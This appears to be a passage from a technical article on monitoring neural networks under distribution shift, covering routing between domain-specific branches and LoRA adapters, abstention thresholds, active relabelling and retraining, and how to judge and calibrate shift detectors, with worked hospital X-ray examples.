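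The method also depends on having good autoencoders. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* supplies them for every layer of Gemma 3, but a team with its own X-ray network would have to train them. It is also uncertain whether the autoencoders' concepts are the best features to use. When Shaheen and Mendelson replaced them with the 32 strongest raw activations, the AUROC on AG News was 75.3%, compared with 91.2% for the same kind of scorer using the concepts. But *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reports different results for Gemma 2 on another task, recognising whether a question has an answer. Simple classifiers trained on the raw activations beat the autoencoders' features within a domain, while on new domains the features ranged from almost random to better than those classifiers.

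## What should the system do once the monitor has named a domain?

If the monitor matches an image to hospital A or hospital B, the system can send it to the version of the network that suits that hospital. This is called routing. If the image matches neither hospital, the system can abstain and pass it to a radiologist. If such images keep arriving, the hospital can collect labels for them and retrain the network.

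Routing adds little overhead when hospital B has retrained the model with a LoRA adapter, because the system can switch the adapter off for images that resemble hospital A's and on for those that resemble B's.

### When does routing beat a single model?

Let $d$ be the domain of an image $x$, and $y$ its label. The probability of the label splits into one part per domain:

$$P(y|x) = \sum_d P(y|x,d)\,P(d|x)$$

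The monitor supplies $P(d|x)$, and the branch of the system built for domain $d$ supplies $P(y|x,d)$. Suppose A's branch gives an image a 10% probability of pneumonia, B's branch gives it 60%, and the monitor gives a 70% probability that the image belongs to B. Weighting each branch's probability by the probability of its domain gives 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.45, which is below 50%, so the system answers "no pneumonia". Hard routing uses only the branch for the more likely domain, here B, so it would answer "pneumonia". The weighted sum uses more information, but it requires running both branches, and all three probabilities must be well calibrated. Both methods need a separate test for inputs from neither domain, such as a knee X-ray.

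Hard routing is easier to analyse. Suppose each branch is right on 90% of images from its own domain and 40% of images from the other domain, and the monitor picks the correct branch for 95% of images. The system's accuracy is then 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 40% = 87.5%.

The alternative might be a single network, trained on both hospitals' images, with an accuracy of 85%. If $c$ is the accuracy on the correct branch, $w$ the accuracy on the wrong one and $s$ the accuracy of the single network, routing wins when the share of correctly routed images exceeds

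$$r^* = \frac{s-w}{c-w} = \frac{85-40}{90-40} = 90\%$$

Many monitors would fail this test. The graininess monitor from the earlier example had an AUROC of 92%, but it assigned only 84.1% of images to the right hospital. With these branches, the system would reach 82% accuracy, which is worse than the single network. If 90% of images came from B, a system that always used B's branch would reach 85% without any monitor.

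The break-even point depends heavily on the wrong branch's accuracy. If the wrong branch were 70% accurate instead of 40%, routing 75% of images correctly would be enough. The calculation also assumes that misrouted images are typical of their domain. But the images from B that a monitor assigns to A are probably the ones that look most like A's, so A's branch may do fairly well on them.

### The Enforced Transfer

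Gao and colleagues built their 2022 system, the Enforced Transfer, around such images. They start with an image network trained on the original domain and cut it after one of its convolutional layers. Two branches replace the rest. Each branch has an encoder that turns the layer's activations into a vector, and further layers that classify the vector. One branch trains on the original domain (the source) and the other on the transferred domain (the target). A component called the probe chooses between the branches.

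The cut comes partway through the network because early layers detect simple features that both domains may share. When applied to the raw input instead, a distance test rejected every target sample as unlike the source.

The probe relies on a discriminator $C$, a small network that learns to tell the source encoder's output from the target encoder's. For activations $x$, the probe runs both encoders, $E_s$ and $E_t$, and joins the discriminator's two results:

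$$c(x) = \left[\,C(E_s(x)),\; C(E_t(x))\,\right]$$

Training samples from each domain give a mean and a covariance for this vector. The probe then computes a new sample's squared Mahalanobis distance to the source, $M_s(x)$, and to the target, $M_t(x)$. To judge whether a distance is normal, it uses the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the training samples' own distances:

$$\mu_s - \lambda_s\sigma_s \le M_s(x) \le \mu_s + \lambda_s\sigma_s$$

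$$\mu_t - \lambda_t\sigma_t \le M_t(x) \le \mu_t + \lambda_t\sigma_t$$

The widths $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_t$ are set by experiment. A sample that passes only the first test goes to the source layers, and one that passes only the second goes to the target layers. The system rejects a sample that fails both. The paper gives no rule for a sample that passes both.

The lower limits are a strange choice because they can reject a sample for being too close to the centre of its domain. If $C$ produces one number, $c(x)$ has two entries, and the training samples' squared distances average exactly 2. For bell-shaped data, the standard deviation of these squared distances is also about 2, so $\lambda = 0.5$ would give an accepted range of about 1 to 3. A sample at the exact centre, with a distance of 0, would fail. Using only an upper limit would avoid this.

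The main experiment tested transfer from recognising emotions in speech to recognising conflict in recordings of 19 couples talking at home about subjects they had disagreed on. Anger in the source data counted as conflict. The table gives F1 scores on the couples' recordings, in percent.

| Cut after | Source layers only | Target layers only | Probe chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 82.8 | 90.3 | 93.1 |
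| Second layer | 78.9 | 88.9 | 87.1 |
| Third layer | 84.0 | 88.9 | 75.3 |
| Fourth layer | 84.4 | 85.8 | 83.2 |

The probe improved on the target layers at only one of four positions. After the third layer it did worse than either branch alone, even though choosing between the two branches at random should usually score between them. The probe may have tended to send samples to the wrong branch when the branches disagreed, or rejected samples may have counted as errors. Gao and colleagues don't report how many samples the probe rejected or how they scored those samples.

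The best result, an F1 of 93.1%, also required just over 3,000 target training samples. With about 2,000, F1 was 86.0%. On handwritten and street-number digits, the system reached 95.4% accuracy in both transfers tested, but cutting the network after the other of its two layers lowered this to 80% to 81%. The system's lead over earlier methods is hard to interpret because it trained on target-domain labels, and at least one of those methods, ADDA, uses none.

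In a later version, Gao and colleagues removed the need for target labels by training the target layers on labels guessed by a separate adaptation method. This version drops the rejection step and describes only two outcomes, source layers or target layers. The system averaged 95.3% on Office-31, a collection of pictures of office objects from three sources, compared with 91.1% for RSDA, which, according to the method section, supplies the guessed labels. Nearly all of that lead came from two of the six transfers. In one of them, the system scored 95.3% and RSDA 77.4%. It is unclear how layers trained on RSDA's guesses could outperform RSDA by so much, and there are no separate results for the two branches on this collection. On Office-Home, a larger collection, the system scored only slightly higher than the best earlier method, 71.5% to 71.3%. The speech results are identical to those in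 the first version, even though the training procedure has changed.

### A discriminator with an opponent

The target encoder is trained to make the discriminator fail, as the feature extractor is in domain-adversarial training. If this training succeeds completely, the probe seems to have no difference between the domains left to detect.

The design avoids part of this problem because the probe uses four kinds of discriminator output, and adversarial training equalises only two of them. Suppose $c(x)$ averages (0.5, 0.8) on source samples and (0.2, 0.5) on target samples. Training has equalised the two 0.5s, which come from source samples in the source encoder and target samples in the target encoder. But they are in different positions in the vector, so the probe can still separate the domains.

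The separation then depends on the 0.8 for source samples in the target encoder and the 0.2 for target samples in the source encoder. The discriminator never receives either combination during training, so both values depend on how it extrapolates. This might help explain why the results vary so much with the position of the cut, although nobody has tested that.

Gao and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes routing mistakes less harmful. If the probe picks the wrong branch, the encoded sample should still resemble that branch's usual input. This raises $w$ in the break-even formula, but it may also make routing less accurate. Adversarial training also lets the target encoder learn from the source collection, which is usually larger. An ordinary domain classifier on the same activations would not have to work against an encoder trained to fool it, but the experiments do not include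 such a classifier.

### Choosing among many LoRA adapters

Users of language models face a larger version of the routing problem. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,300 public adapters for the smallest Llama 2 model alone, and questions arrive without a label for the right adapter.

LoGo, the method of Lee and colleagues, chooses adapters by how strongly each one responds to the question. It runs the question through the model once with every adapter attached and measures the length of each adapter's output, $\|BAx\|$, at the last token in the last block. A variant uses the entropy of that output instead. LoGo keeps the 20 adapters with the highest scores and sums their outputs, weighted by score. If it kept only two, with lengths 6 and 3, they would get weights of 2/3 and 1/3. The method needs no training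 data from the adapters' makers. With 260 adapters, each answer to a set of reasoning puzzles took about 2 seconds, compared with 0.5 for the model without adapters.

One weakness is that length depends on the adapter as well as the input. Doubling every weight in $B$ doubles the adapter's score on all inputs without making it more relevant to any of them. Lee and colleagues remove such differences in their chart of responses by rescaling each adapter's values to run from 0 to 1, but the selection rule uses the raw lengths.

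D Souza, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAWeaver*, use the direction of the response instead. For each adapter they average the layer's input over examples from the adapter's training data and pass the average, $\mu$, through the adapter. A new question with average input $h$ gets the score

$$S = \cos\left(BAh,\; BA\mu\right)$$

Suppose one adapter's response to a question is (6, 0), but its typical response points along (0, 1). The response has length 6 but scores 0, because the two directions are perpendicular. Another adapter responds with (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and scores 1, because it points exactly in that adapter's typical direction. LoGo would choose the first adapter because its response is longer, and LoRAWeaver would choose the second because its score is higher. LoRAWeaver makes a separate choice at every layer that has adapters.

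D Souza and colleagues compared the two methods on 48 language tasks, each with its own adapter. They also tested LoRARetriever, which trains an encoder to match questions with adapters. In half the tests, they withheld the adapter trained for the task. The table gives the average score across the tasks' various measures.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, adapter available | Llama 2 7B, withheld | Llama 2 13B, adapter available | Llama 2 13B, withheld |
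|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the task's own adapter | 58.2 | – | 62.7 | – |
| LoRAWeaver | 50.2 | 47.7 | 56.9 | 54.5 |
| LoRARetriever | 52.1 | 46.0 | 54.6 | 47.0 |
| LoGo (length) | 46.0 | 45.6 | 50.9 | 49.8 |

Withholding the right adapter barely affected LoGo, which suggests that LoGo seldom gave that adapter much weight when it was available. LoRAWeaver did better but still scored 8 points below the right adapter on the smaller model. Selecting the adapter by each question's true domain would have gained those points.

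The other methods use a separate encoder to turn the text into a vector and compare it with examples from each domain, without using the adapters' responses. *HiLoRA* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fits a Gaussian distribution to 20 examples per adapter. An adapter's score is the logarithm of the question's probability density under its Gaussian, divided by the number of dimensions. HiLoRA keeps the adapters with positive scores, then uses only the parts of each one that respond most strongly to each token. On ten tasks about whether one sentence follows from another, five of them with their own adapter in the pool, it averaged 63.4%, compared with 65.1% for the tasks' own adapters and 57.0% for LoRARetriever. The gain of up to 55% claimed in the abstract matches the gap to the weakest baseline, which merges all adapters into one. In the tests on coreference (working out what a pronoun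 refers to), HiLoRA scored 61.6, the merged adapter 7.0 and the best rival method 61.0.

LORAUTER, the system of Dhasade and colleagues, first finds out which adapter is best at each of 48 tasks by testing the adapters on up to 200 labelled examples per task. It then compares a new question with the average vector of each task, picks the three closest tasks, and adds their adapters' outputs with weights $p_i$ based on similarity:

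$$h' = Wx + \sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i\,B_iA_i\,x$$

This resembles the routing formula, with $p_i$ in place of $P(d|x)$, but it mixes values inside the network rather than final probabilities, and later layers can transform the mixture in ways that no single adapter would. With Llama 2 7B, LORAUTER reached 101.2% of the performance of the tasks' own adapters. That figure is an average of per-task ratios, so a large relative gain on a low-scoring task can lift it above 100%.

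None of these results settles the break-even question, because none compares routing with one adapter trained on everything. McGiff, Mekaoui and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *AutoAdapt*. They sorted 509,174 instructions into 17 clusters, trained one adapter on each, and sent every question to the adapter whose cluster had the closest average vector. A language model judge rated the specialised adapter's answer better in 858 of 1,700 cases (50.5%). Across 14 benchmarks, the overall difference was not statistically significant, but it varied a lot by task. Routing scored 2.5 points higher on school mathematics and 7.3 points lower on a programming test. McGiff and colleagues suggest that programming tasks benefit from shared training. Clusters based on topic may also separate questions that require the same skill.

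### Inputs that match no adapter

Each method has a default for questions that belong to none of its domains, and none of the defaults is to reject the question.

| Method | What it compares | What it needs besides the adapters | If nothing fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoGo | Length or entropy of each adapter's output | Nothing | Uses the 20 highest-scoring adapters |
| LoRAWeaver | Direction of each adapter's output | Examples of each adapter's training data | Uses the best-aligned adapters |
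| HiLoRA | Fit of the text to each domain | 20 examples per adapter | Uses more adapters |
| LORAUTER | Similarity of the text to each task | Labelled examples of each task | Uses the three closest tasks' adapters |
| AutoAdapt | Similarity of the text to each cluster | The instructions in each cluster | Uses the closest cluster's adapter |

HiLoRA reacts to a poor fit by widening its choice. If the best score is −9, it activates nine adapters. (Its dividing line of zero is somewhat arbitrary, since doubling every value in the encoder's vectors would lower all scores by 0.69.)

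Blending adapters can be sensible for language tasks. When Dhasade and colleagues removed both the task and its adapter, LORAUTER reached 88.4% of the missing adapter's performance with three adapters and 81.8% with one. Replacing the curated adapters with 1,567 public ones lowered the three-adapter result only to 85.7%. HiLoRA lost more in a harder test that withheld every adapter for a family of tasks. It scored 46.5 on the sentence-pair tasks, compared with 63.1 for the missing adapters.

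Language tasks share skills such as following instructions, so a related adapter can help with an unfamiliar one. But neither "pneumonia" nor "no pneumonia" answers a useful question about a knee X-ray, and no mixture of A's and B's branches can change that. A hospital could still use one of these routers if it added a minimum score below which the system gives no answer. Lee and colleagues warn that LoGo's selections may not be relevant for inputs far from the adapters' training data.

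### When should the system refuse to answer?

The right threshold for refusal depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a refusal. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and sending an image to a radiologist has a loss of 0.2. If the system's answer is right with probability $p$, the expected loss from answering is $1-p$, so the system should answer only when $p$ is at least 80%.

The monitor's output helps estimate $p$. If an image belongs to B with probability $q$ and otherwise to A, B's branch from the routing example answers correctly with probability $0.9q + 0.4(1-q)$. This reaches 80% when $q$ is 80%. If there is also a 10% chance that the image belongs to neither hospital, in which case any answer counts as wrong, $q$ has to be at least 88% to reach 80%. A real system could replace the branches' average accuracies with calibrated confidence for the individual image, since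 some images from B are harder than others.

Refusals can make a system look better than it is. Suppose a network reads 850 of 1,000 images correctly. If the system refuses 100 images, 60 of which the network would have misread, it is right on 810 of the remaining 900. Its accuracy rises from 85% to 90%, although the network has not improved and a radiologist has 100 more images to read. The Enforced Transfer's F1 scores are therefore difficult to judge without its rejection rate.

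For language models, abstention often takes the form of scoping, which means limiting a model to a permitted subject. A medical assistant, for example, might decline to write computer programs. LoRA-BAM's boxes and Shaheen and Mendelson's concept transitions can both test whether an input is within scope. But they learn the boundary from a reference set of example texts, and the permitted subject may be wider or narrower than those examples. LoRA-BAM rejected just over half of the anatomy questions, but the operator of a medical assistant would probably want most of them answered. The operator therefore has to decide which neighbouring subjects to allow and include examples of them in the reference set.

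A monitor that checks only the question might accept a request for a program that sorts patients by blood pressure, because the request contains medical words. Checking the answer as well, as Zhang, Xiao and colleagues do with their likelihood ratio, would help. But the system has to generate the answer first, which wastes computation if it then withholds that answer. Either check can fail, because a user can keep rewording a request until the monitor accepts it.

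### Collecting labels and retraining

If hospital C starts sending its X-rays to B, refusing them all would permanently add to the radiologists' workload. Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (*Into the Unknown*, 2021) propose active monitoring, in which the monitor's warnings determine which inputs get labels, and those labels are then used to update both the network and the monitor.

Their monitor forms clusters as the box monitors do, but it measures a distance instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. For a cluster with centre $c$ and a bounding box that reaches $r_i$ from the centre along feature $i$, the distance of a new feature vector $p$ is

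$$d(p) = \max_i \frac{|c_i - p_i|}{r_i}$$

With a centre of (2, 5) and radii of 1 and 2, the vector (2.5, 8) has a distance of 1.5, the larger of 0.5/1 and 3/2. The monitor uses the closest cluster of the predicted class and at first warns whenever the distance exceeds 1. The procedure then runs as follows:

- When the monitor warns, a person receives the input and the distance and supplies the correct label. The labelled input joins the training data.
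- The system tracks precision for the monitor, which is the share of its warnings that were correct, and for the network, which is the share of its predictions that were correct.
- If the monitor's precision is below the desired 90%, the system adjusts the monitor. Each class has its own warning threshold, which can rise above 1.
- If the network's precision falls below 95% of its original value, or a new class has enough labelled examples, the system retrains the network and rebuilds the monitor. "Enough" means 5% of the average number of training examples per class.

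With 50,000 images and two diagnoses, a new class would need 1,250 labelled examples. The network and the monitor have to change together because retraining moves the features and makes the old clusters inaccurate. An outdated monitor would also keep warning about the class the network had just learned. To limit forgetting, the system keeps a sample of the earlier training data.

Lukina and colleagues designed the method for new classes rather than new domains. Images from hospital C would have the same two labels as before, so only the drop in precision could trigger retraining. The system calculates precision only from labelled inputs, and people label only those the monitor reports. If C's images fall inside the existing boxes and the network misreads them, nobody will notice the errors. Also labelling a small random sample of accepted images would expose them.

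The method also assumes that a person can supply the correct label immediately. The paper gives medical imaging as a field where there may be no such person. A radiologist may be unsure about a faint shadow, and a confirmed diagnosis can take days.

A system with separate adapters can add a domain without retraining the rest. McGiff and colleagues tested this by adding a legal adapter to their 17 and computing its cluster's average vector from 1,000 legal instructions. Of 8,500 test questions, 8,472 went to the same adapter as before, and most of the 28 that moved were about tax, liability or registering a business. The judge preferred the legal adapter's answer to the old system's on 126 of 200 new legal questions. However, the legal adapter gave the reference answers a slightly lower probability than the old system did, so it did better on one measure and slightly worse on the other. Adding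 hospital C would similarly mean adding a third adapter and a third set of reference features, and leaving A's and B's branches unchanged.

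## How reliable are these monitors in use?

A team can judge a monitor by how often it names the right domain or by how many of the network's errors it catches. These two measures can differ a lot, because a monitor can correctly assign an X-ray to hospital B and B's branch of the network can still misread it.

### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argued for counting errors. If $\Omega(x)$ is the true answer for input $x$, the scope of a network $f$ is the set of inputs that it answers correctly:

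$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

An ideal monitor rejects only the inputs that the network gets wrong, and all of them. A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs also rejects unfamiliar inputs that the network gets right, and it accepts familiar ones that the network gets wrong.

To see how much this matters, the study simulated a perfect detector that always identified foreign images correctly. It tested the detector in 54 cases, combining three image collections, nine kinds of foreign images for each, and two networks. The foreign images showed new classes, had altered brightness or sharpness, or contained small changes designed to fool the network. With new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in the median case, all of them on familiar images. With the other two types, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

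Their brightness example shows both failures. One network classified 93.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2 and 37.9% at a factor of 4. The table shows the results of applying these accuracies to 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 brightened ones, assuming a perfect detector that rejects every brightened image.

| Brightness factor | Errors on ordinary images | Errors on brightened images | Share of all errors caught | Share of rejected images that were errors |
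|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63 | 196 | 76% | 20% |
| 3 | 63 | 448 | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 63 | 621 | 91% | 62% |

At a factor of 2, four out of five rejections discard a correct answer.

The share of errors a monitor catches also depends on how common foreign inputs are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images show new classes and the network misclassifies 7% of the other 990. It then makes about 79 errors, including the 10 new-class images, and a perfect detector of foreign inputs catches only those 10, or 13%.

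Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on the measure used. The box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues caught the largest share of errors, but another monitor detected a larger share of foreign inputs. A team that chooses a monitor by how well it detects foreign inputs can therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

However, a domain label has uses that an error warning does not. A router needs the domain label to choose a branch. Retraining changes a network's scope but not the source of an image, so a team can test a new monitor with its old domain labels.

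Domain labels also help with audits. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, recommend logging every verdict so that a team can later look for failures the monitor missed. They also suggest comparing how often a monitor flags different groups of patients. The paper proposes this design but does not test it. At hospital B, such a log might show that one clinic's images have started to resemble A's before anyone knows whether diagnoses have become less accurate.

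### Harmless and harmful shifts

A domain monitor can raise an alarm about a harmless change. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, a 2021 paper, argues that alarms should distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones, because unnecessary alarms cause delays and raise costs.

In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) took PathGen-CLIP and, without retraining it, tested it on Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node images from five hospitals. The model labels a tissue image "tumour" or "normal" by comparing it with a written description of each. Hospitals 1 to 3 use the same type of scanner, and their images served as the reference. Hospitals 4 and 5 each use a different type.

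Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of these two hospitals. They measured each batch's distance from the reference images and divided it by the typical distance for a reference batch.

| Measure | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, relative to a reference batch | About 130 times | About 270 times |
| Change in AUROC for detecting tumours | Down 23 to 25 points | Up 3 to 6 points |
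| Change in confidence index | Down 0.05 to 0.06 | Up 0.09 to 0.12 |

Hospital 5's images had shifted about twice as far as hospital 4's by Mahalanobis distance, yet the model did slightly better on them than on the reference images. Two other distance measures were about 25 times their reference values at both hospitals, so they could not be used to identify the harmful shift either.

The confidence index did separate the two hospitals. For $n$ images with tumour probabilities $p_i$, it is

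$$\text{CDI} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|p_i - 0.5\right|$$

The index is 0 if every probability is 0.5, and 1 if every probability is either 0 or 1. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give an index of 0.7.

This is weak evidence that confidence tracks accuracy in general, because the 40 batches come from only two hospitals. The batches from hospital 4 must overlap, since 20 batches of 5,000 require 100,000 images and the hospital supplied 34,904. Confidence can also stay high when accuracy falls. On unfamiliar kinds of text, only 69% of the text detector's confident predictions were right, yet that detector would have had an index of at least 0.89. Every batch contained equal numbers of tumour and normal images, so the batches didn't test how the index changes with the proportion of tumours. If a model is more confident about normal tissue, a hospital with fewer tumours will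 have a higher index even if the model is no more accurate there.

### Detecting failure through disagreement

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement between versions of a network instead of its average confidence. If several versions fit the training data about equally well but give different answers on new data, the training data did not settle those answers. Their method, D3M, works on batches:

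- Train the network with a last layer that produces a distribution of possible scores for each input, so that sampling from it gives many alternative sets of predictions.
- Take a batch of familiar inputs that the network has not trained on. Draw 5,000 alternative sets of predictions and record the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the network's usual answers.
- Repeat this for 1,000 familiar batches to learn the normal range.
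- In use, compute the same highest rate for each new batch, and raise an alarm if it falls in the top 10% of the familiar rates.

Suppose the batches have 50 images, and the highest disagreement rate is below 16% for nine in ten familiar batches. If one alternative disagrees with the network on 13 images of a new batch, the rate is 26%, so the monitor raises an alarm. Running the monitor doesn't require a diagnosis or the original training images.

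The next table gives the percentage of harmful batches that D3M flagged. The heart-disease data come from hospitals that were not in the training data. CIFAR-10.1 is a collection built to resemble CIFAR-10, but many networks do slightly worse on it. The last row gives results for a test that trains a domain classifier and checks whether it does better than guessing.

| Method and batch size | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17, hospital 5 |
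|---|---|---|---|
| D3M, 10 inputs | 38 | 40 | 89 |
| D3M, 20 inputs | 25 | 45 | 93 |
| D3M, 50 inputs | 69 | 74 | 99 |
| D3M, 100 inputs | 93 | 91 | 100 |
| D3M, 200 inputs | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Domain classifier, 50 inputs | 98 | 4 | 59 |

The domain classifier did better than D3M on the heart disease data, but it almost never flagged CIFAR-10.1. The network loses accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 even though its images look nearly the same as those in CIFAR-10.

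Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on harmless shifts using hospital records of more than 200,000 patients, with networks trained to predict death within 14 days. A network trained on older records lost little or no accuracy on later ones, and D3M raised few alarms. They then trained a network on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on batches that included more and more patients over 85. Accuracy fell, and D3M detected the change. The other methods detected it too, so the test on later records is the better evidence that D3M can ignore a harmless change.

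D3M cannot detect every harmful change. Its guarantees assume that the rule from input to label stays the same, so it would not detect that a hospital's radiologists define pneumonia differently. It can also fail when the original network is poor, because the alternative versions may already disagree about many familiar images and disagree no more about new ones. Nguyen and colleagues prove that in this case the detection rate stays close to the false-alarm rate, no matter how large the batch is.

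The reported rates are probably also optimistic. Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings partly by how well they detected harmful shifts, and a hospital may have no examples of such shifts. They also repeated the experiment until they had ten runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on familiar data, and reported only those. Even among these runs, the detection rate on heart-disease batches of 50 had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. A hospital can at least check the false-alarm rate on its own familiar images before using the monitor.

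Nguyen and colleagues treat Camelyon17's hospital 5 as a harmful shift for a network trained on hospitals 1 to 3, while Guan and Zhou found it harmless for PathGen-CLIP. Whether a shift is harmful therefore depends on the network as well as the data, so a hospital cannot use one fixed list of safe and unsafe sources for every model.

If true answers arrive later, a monitor can measure the damage directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines harm by the running risk $\bar R_t$, the average error over all time steps so far. A shift is harmful if this exceeds the original error $R_0$ by more than a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$:

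$$\bar R_t > R_0 + \epsilon$$

Suppose the error is 5% for ten weeks and then jumps to 15%, and the tolerance is 3 points. The running average passes 8% only in the fifth week after the jump, because it still includes the ten weeks at 5%. An average over recent weeks would react faster but would vary more by chance.

### The best score depends on the network

If Hospital B retrains its network, the monitoring score it chose may no longer be the best one. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* compared 22 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional image network trained from scratch, and on a vision transformer (ViT) fine-tuned from pretrained weights. The study used three training methods and four familiar image collections, and it grouped foreign collections into near, middle and far by their distance from the familiar one in the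 features of CLIP.

| What the score had to detect | Best scores on VGG-13 | Best scores on the fine-tuned ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar images | Based on class probabilities | Based on class probabilities |
| Near foreign images | Energy and the largest logit | No consistent winner |
| Middle foreign images | Energy and distances to class means or decision boundaries | Mostly the error in rebuilding the features from their main patterns |
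| Far foreign images | Distances to class means or decision boundaries, and similarity to neighbours | Mostly the part of the features outside those main patterns |

The simple probability scores were best at finding errors on familiar images but were seldom best at detecting foreign ones. This agrees with what Guérin and colleagues found, that different monitors work best for the two tasks.

The paper's explanation is the shape of the feature space. In VGG-13, each class formed a tight cluster aligned with its output weights, so distances to classes were informative. The fine-tuned ViT's features were less tightly organised. But the two networks also differ in architecture and pretraining, so this comparison alone doesn't show how much retraining matters. A study by Krumpl and colleagues, which the paper cites, better isolates the effect of training by comparing 56 ResNet-50 networks trained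 with different recipes. None of the 21 detectors was best for all of them.

Neither study compared a network before and after light retraining, but together they give good reason to recheck the monitor after each retraining. Hospital B should rebuild the monitor each time, then test several scores on saved images whose source it knows.

If B has no foreign images for this test, it might choose a score from the shape of the feature space alone. The same paper trained a predictor to do this on VGG-13 networks and tested it on ResNet-18, another convolutional network. The predictor takes eight measurements of a network's last layer and produces a shortlist of about eight scores. The next table shows the excess error over the best possible choice of score, so lower is better.

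| Choice of scores | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single score for every network | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Random shortlist of the same size | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Predicted shortlist | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The paper reports an improvement of 55% to 80% over the single score, but a random shortlist gives much of the same improvement. The paper grades each shortlist by its best member, which a team could not identify without foreign images. On fine-tuned ViTs and 47 ImageNet models, the predicted shortlist was about as good as a random one. For now, this method can narrow the choice for closely related convolutional networks, but it cannot replace testing.

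### When one domain is rare

Suppose the retrained network runs at a site where only 1% of inputs come from the transferred domain. The monitor detects 95% of them and raises a false alarm on 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 images, 100 come from the transferred domain and the monitor flags 95 of those. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 others. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 495} \approx 16\%$$

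Most alarms are false because images that should not trigger an alarm are 99 times as common as images that should. If each domain supplied half the images, 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. AUROC and FPR@95 do not change with these frequencies, so a team cannot detect this problem from a benchmark result. At the same site, fewer than 3% of alarms from the graininess monitor, which has an FPR@95 of 36%, would be correct.

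Routing images based on such alarms can be less accurate than having no monitor. In the earlier routing example, a monitor that chose the correct branch for 95% of images gave 87.5% accuracy. If 99% of images come from one domain, always using that domain's branch gives 89.5%.

A team that knows the frequencies can raise the threshold to match. In the graininess example, an image is more likely to come from hospital B than from A only if the likelihood ratio exceeds 99 to 1. That requires

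$$2x - 2 > \log 99, \quad\text{or}\quad x > 3.3$$

At this threshold, about two thirds of alarms are correct, but the monitor detects only 10% of B's images. A higher threshold makes each alarm more likely to be correct, but it doesn't make the monitor better at telling the hospitals apart.

### Choosing a threshold without foreign samples

Guérin and colleagues gave each monitor with an adjustable threshold the setting that produced its best F1 score. Finding that setting takes labelled examples of what the monitor should reject, and a hospital may have none. It can still set a threshold from familiar images, for example by flagging the 5% with the highest scores. (The two-stage domain filter sets its first threshold in a similar way.)

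The images used to set the threshold should come from outside the training set, like those used to measure the domain classifier's error rate. Using more images also makes the false-alarm rate more predictable. With 200 images, only ten determine a 5% threshold, so the false-alarm rate in use could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%. With 5,000 images, the range narrows to about 4.4% to 5.6%.

Original-domain images alone are not enough to predict how many transferred-domain images a monitor will miss. Suppose hospital A's monitor flags any image whose graininess is more than 1.96 from the mean of A's images, which is 0. With the same threshold and the same images from A, the monitor detects 52% of hospital B's images if their mean graininess is 2, but only 17% if it is 1.

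Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest testing monitors on artificially altered images and recalibrating them regularly. Such tests can expose a monitor that does not work at all, but a monitor that detects one kind of alteration may miss another. On the street scenes, GradNorm detected artificial fog well but failed on inserted objects.

The right balance between missed shifts and false alarms also depends on what happens after an alarm. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) describes a detector for safety-critical use that limits missed shifts to 10% but allows up to 90% false alarms. That could make sense for a robot that can easily stop and wait, but it would be useless in a hospital where every alarm takes a radiologist's time.

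### One image or a whole batch

A monitor can classify a batch of images from one source much more reliably than a single image. In the graininess example, the best threshold mislabels 15.9% of single images. The average graininess of ten images from one hospital varies much less, so the same threshold mislabels only about 0.08% of such batches.

Batches also help with neighbouring domains. If B's mean graininess were 0.5 instead of 2, scoring images one at a time would give an AUROC of only 64%. With batches of 100 images, a threshold halfway between the two means would mislabel about 0.6% of batches.

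These figures assume that each batch comes from one hospital. If a batch of 100 contains 10 of B's images and 90 of A's, its expected average is 0.2. A monitor that raises false alarms on 5% of A's batches would flag this one about 64% of the time. The alarm would not show which images are B's, so sending the whole batch to B's branch would misroute the 90 from A.

A changing mixture can also make a fixed threshold unsuitable. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) examines this with a stream of CIFAR-10 photographs in which the share of street-number images rises from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. The quantity to monitor is the detector's total error, which counts both false alarms and misses. For a detector with 5% false alarms and 40% misses, a foreign share of $\pi$ gives a total error of

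$$0.05(1-\pi) + 0.40\,\pi$$

This is 5% when every image is familiar, passes 10% when about one image in seven is foreign, and reaches 40% when all are.

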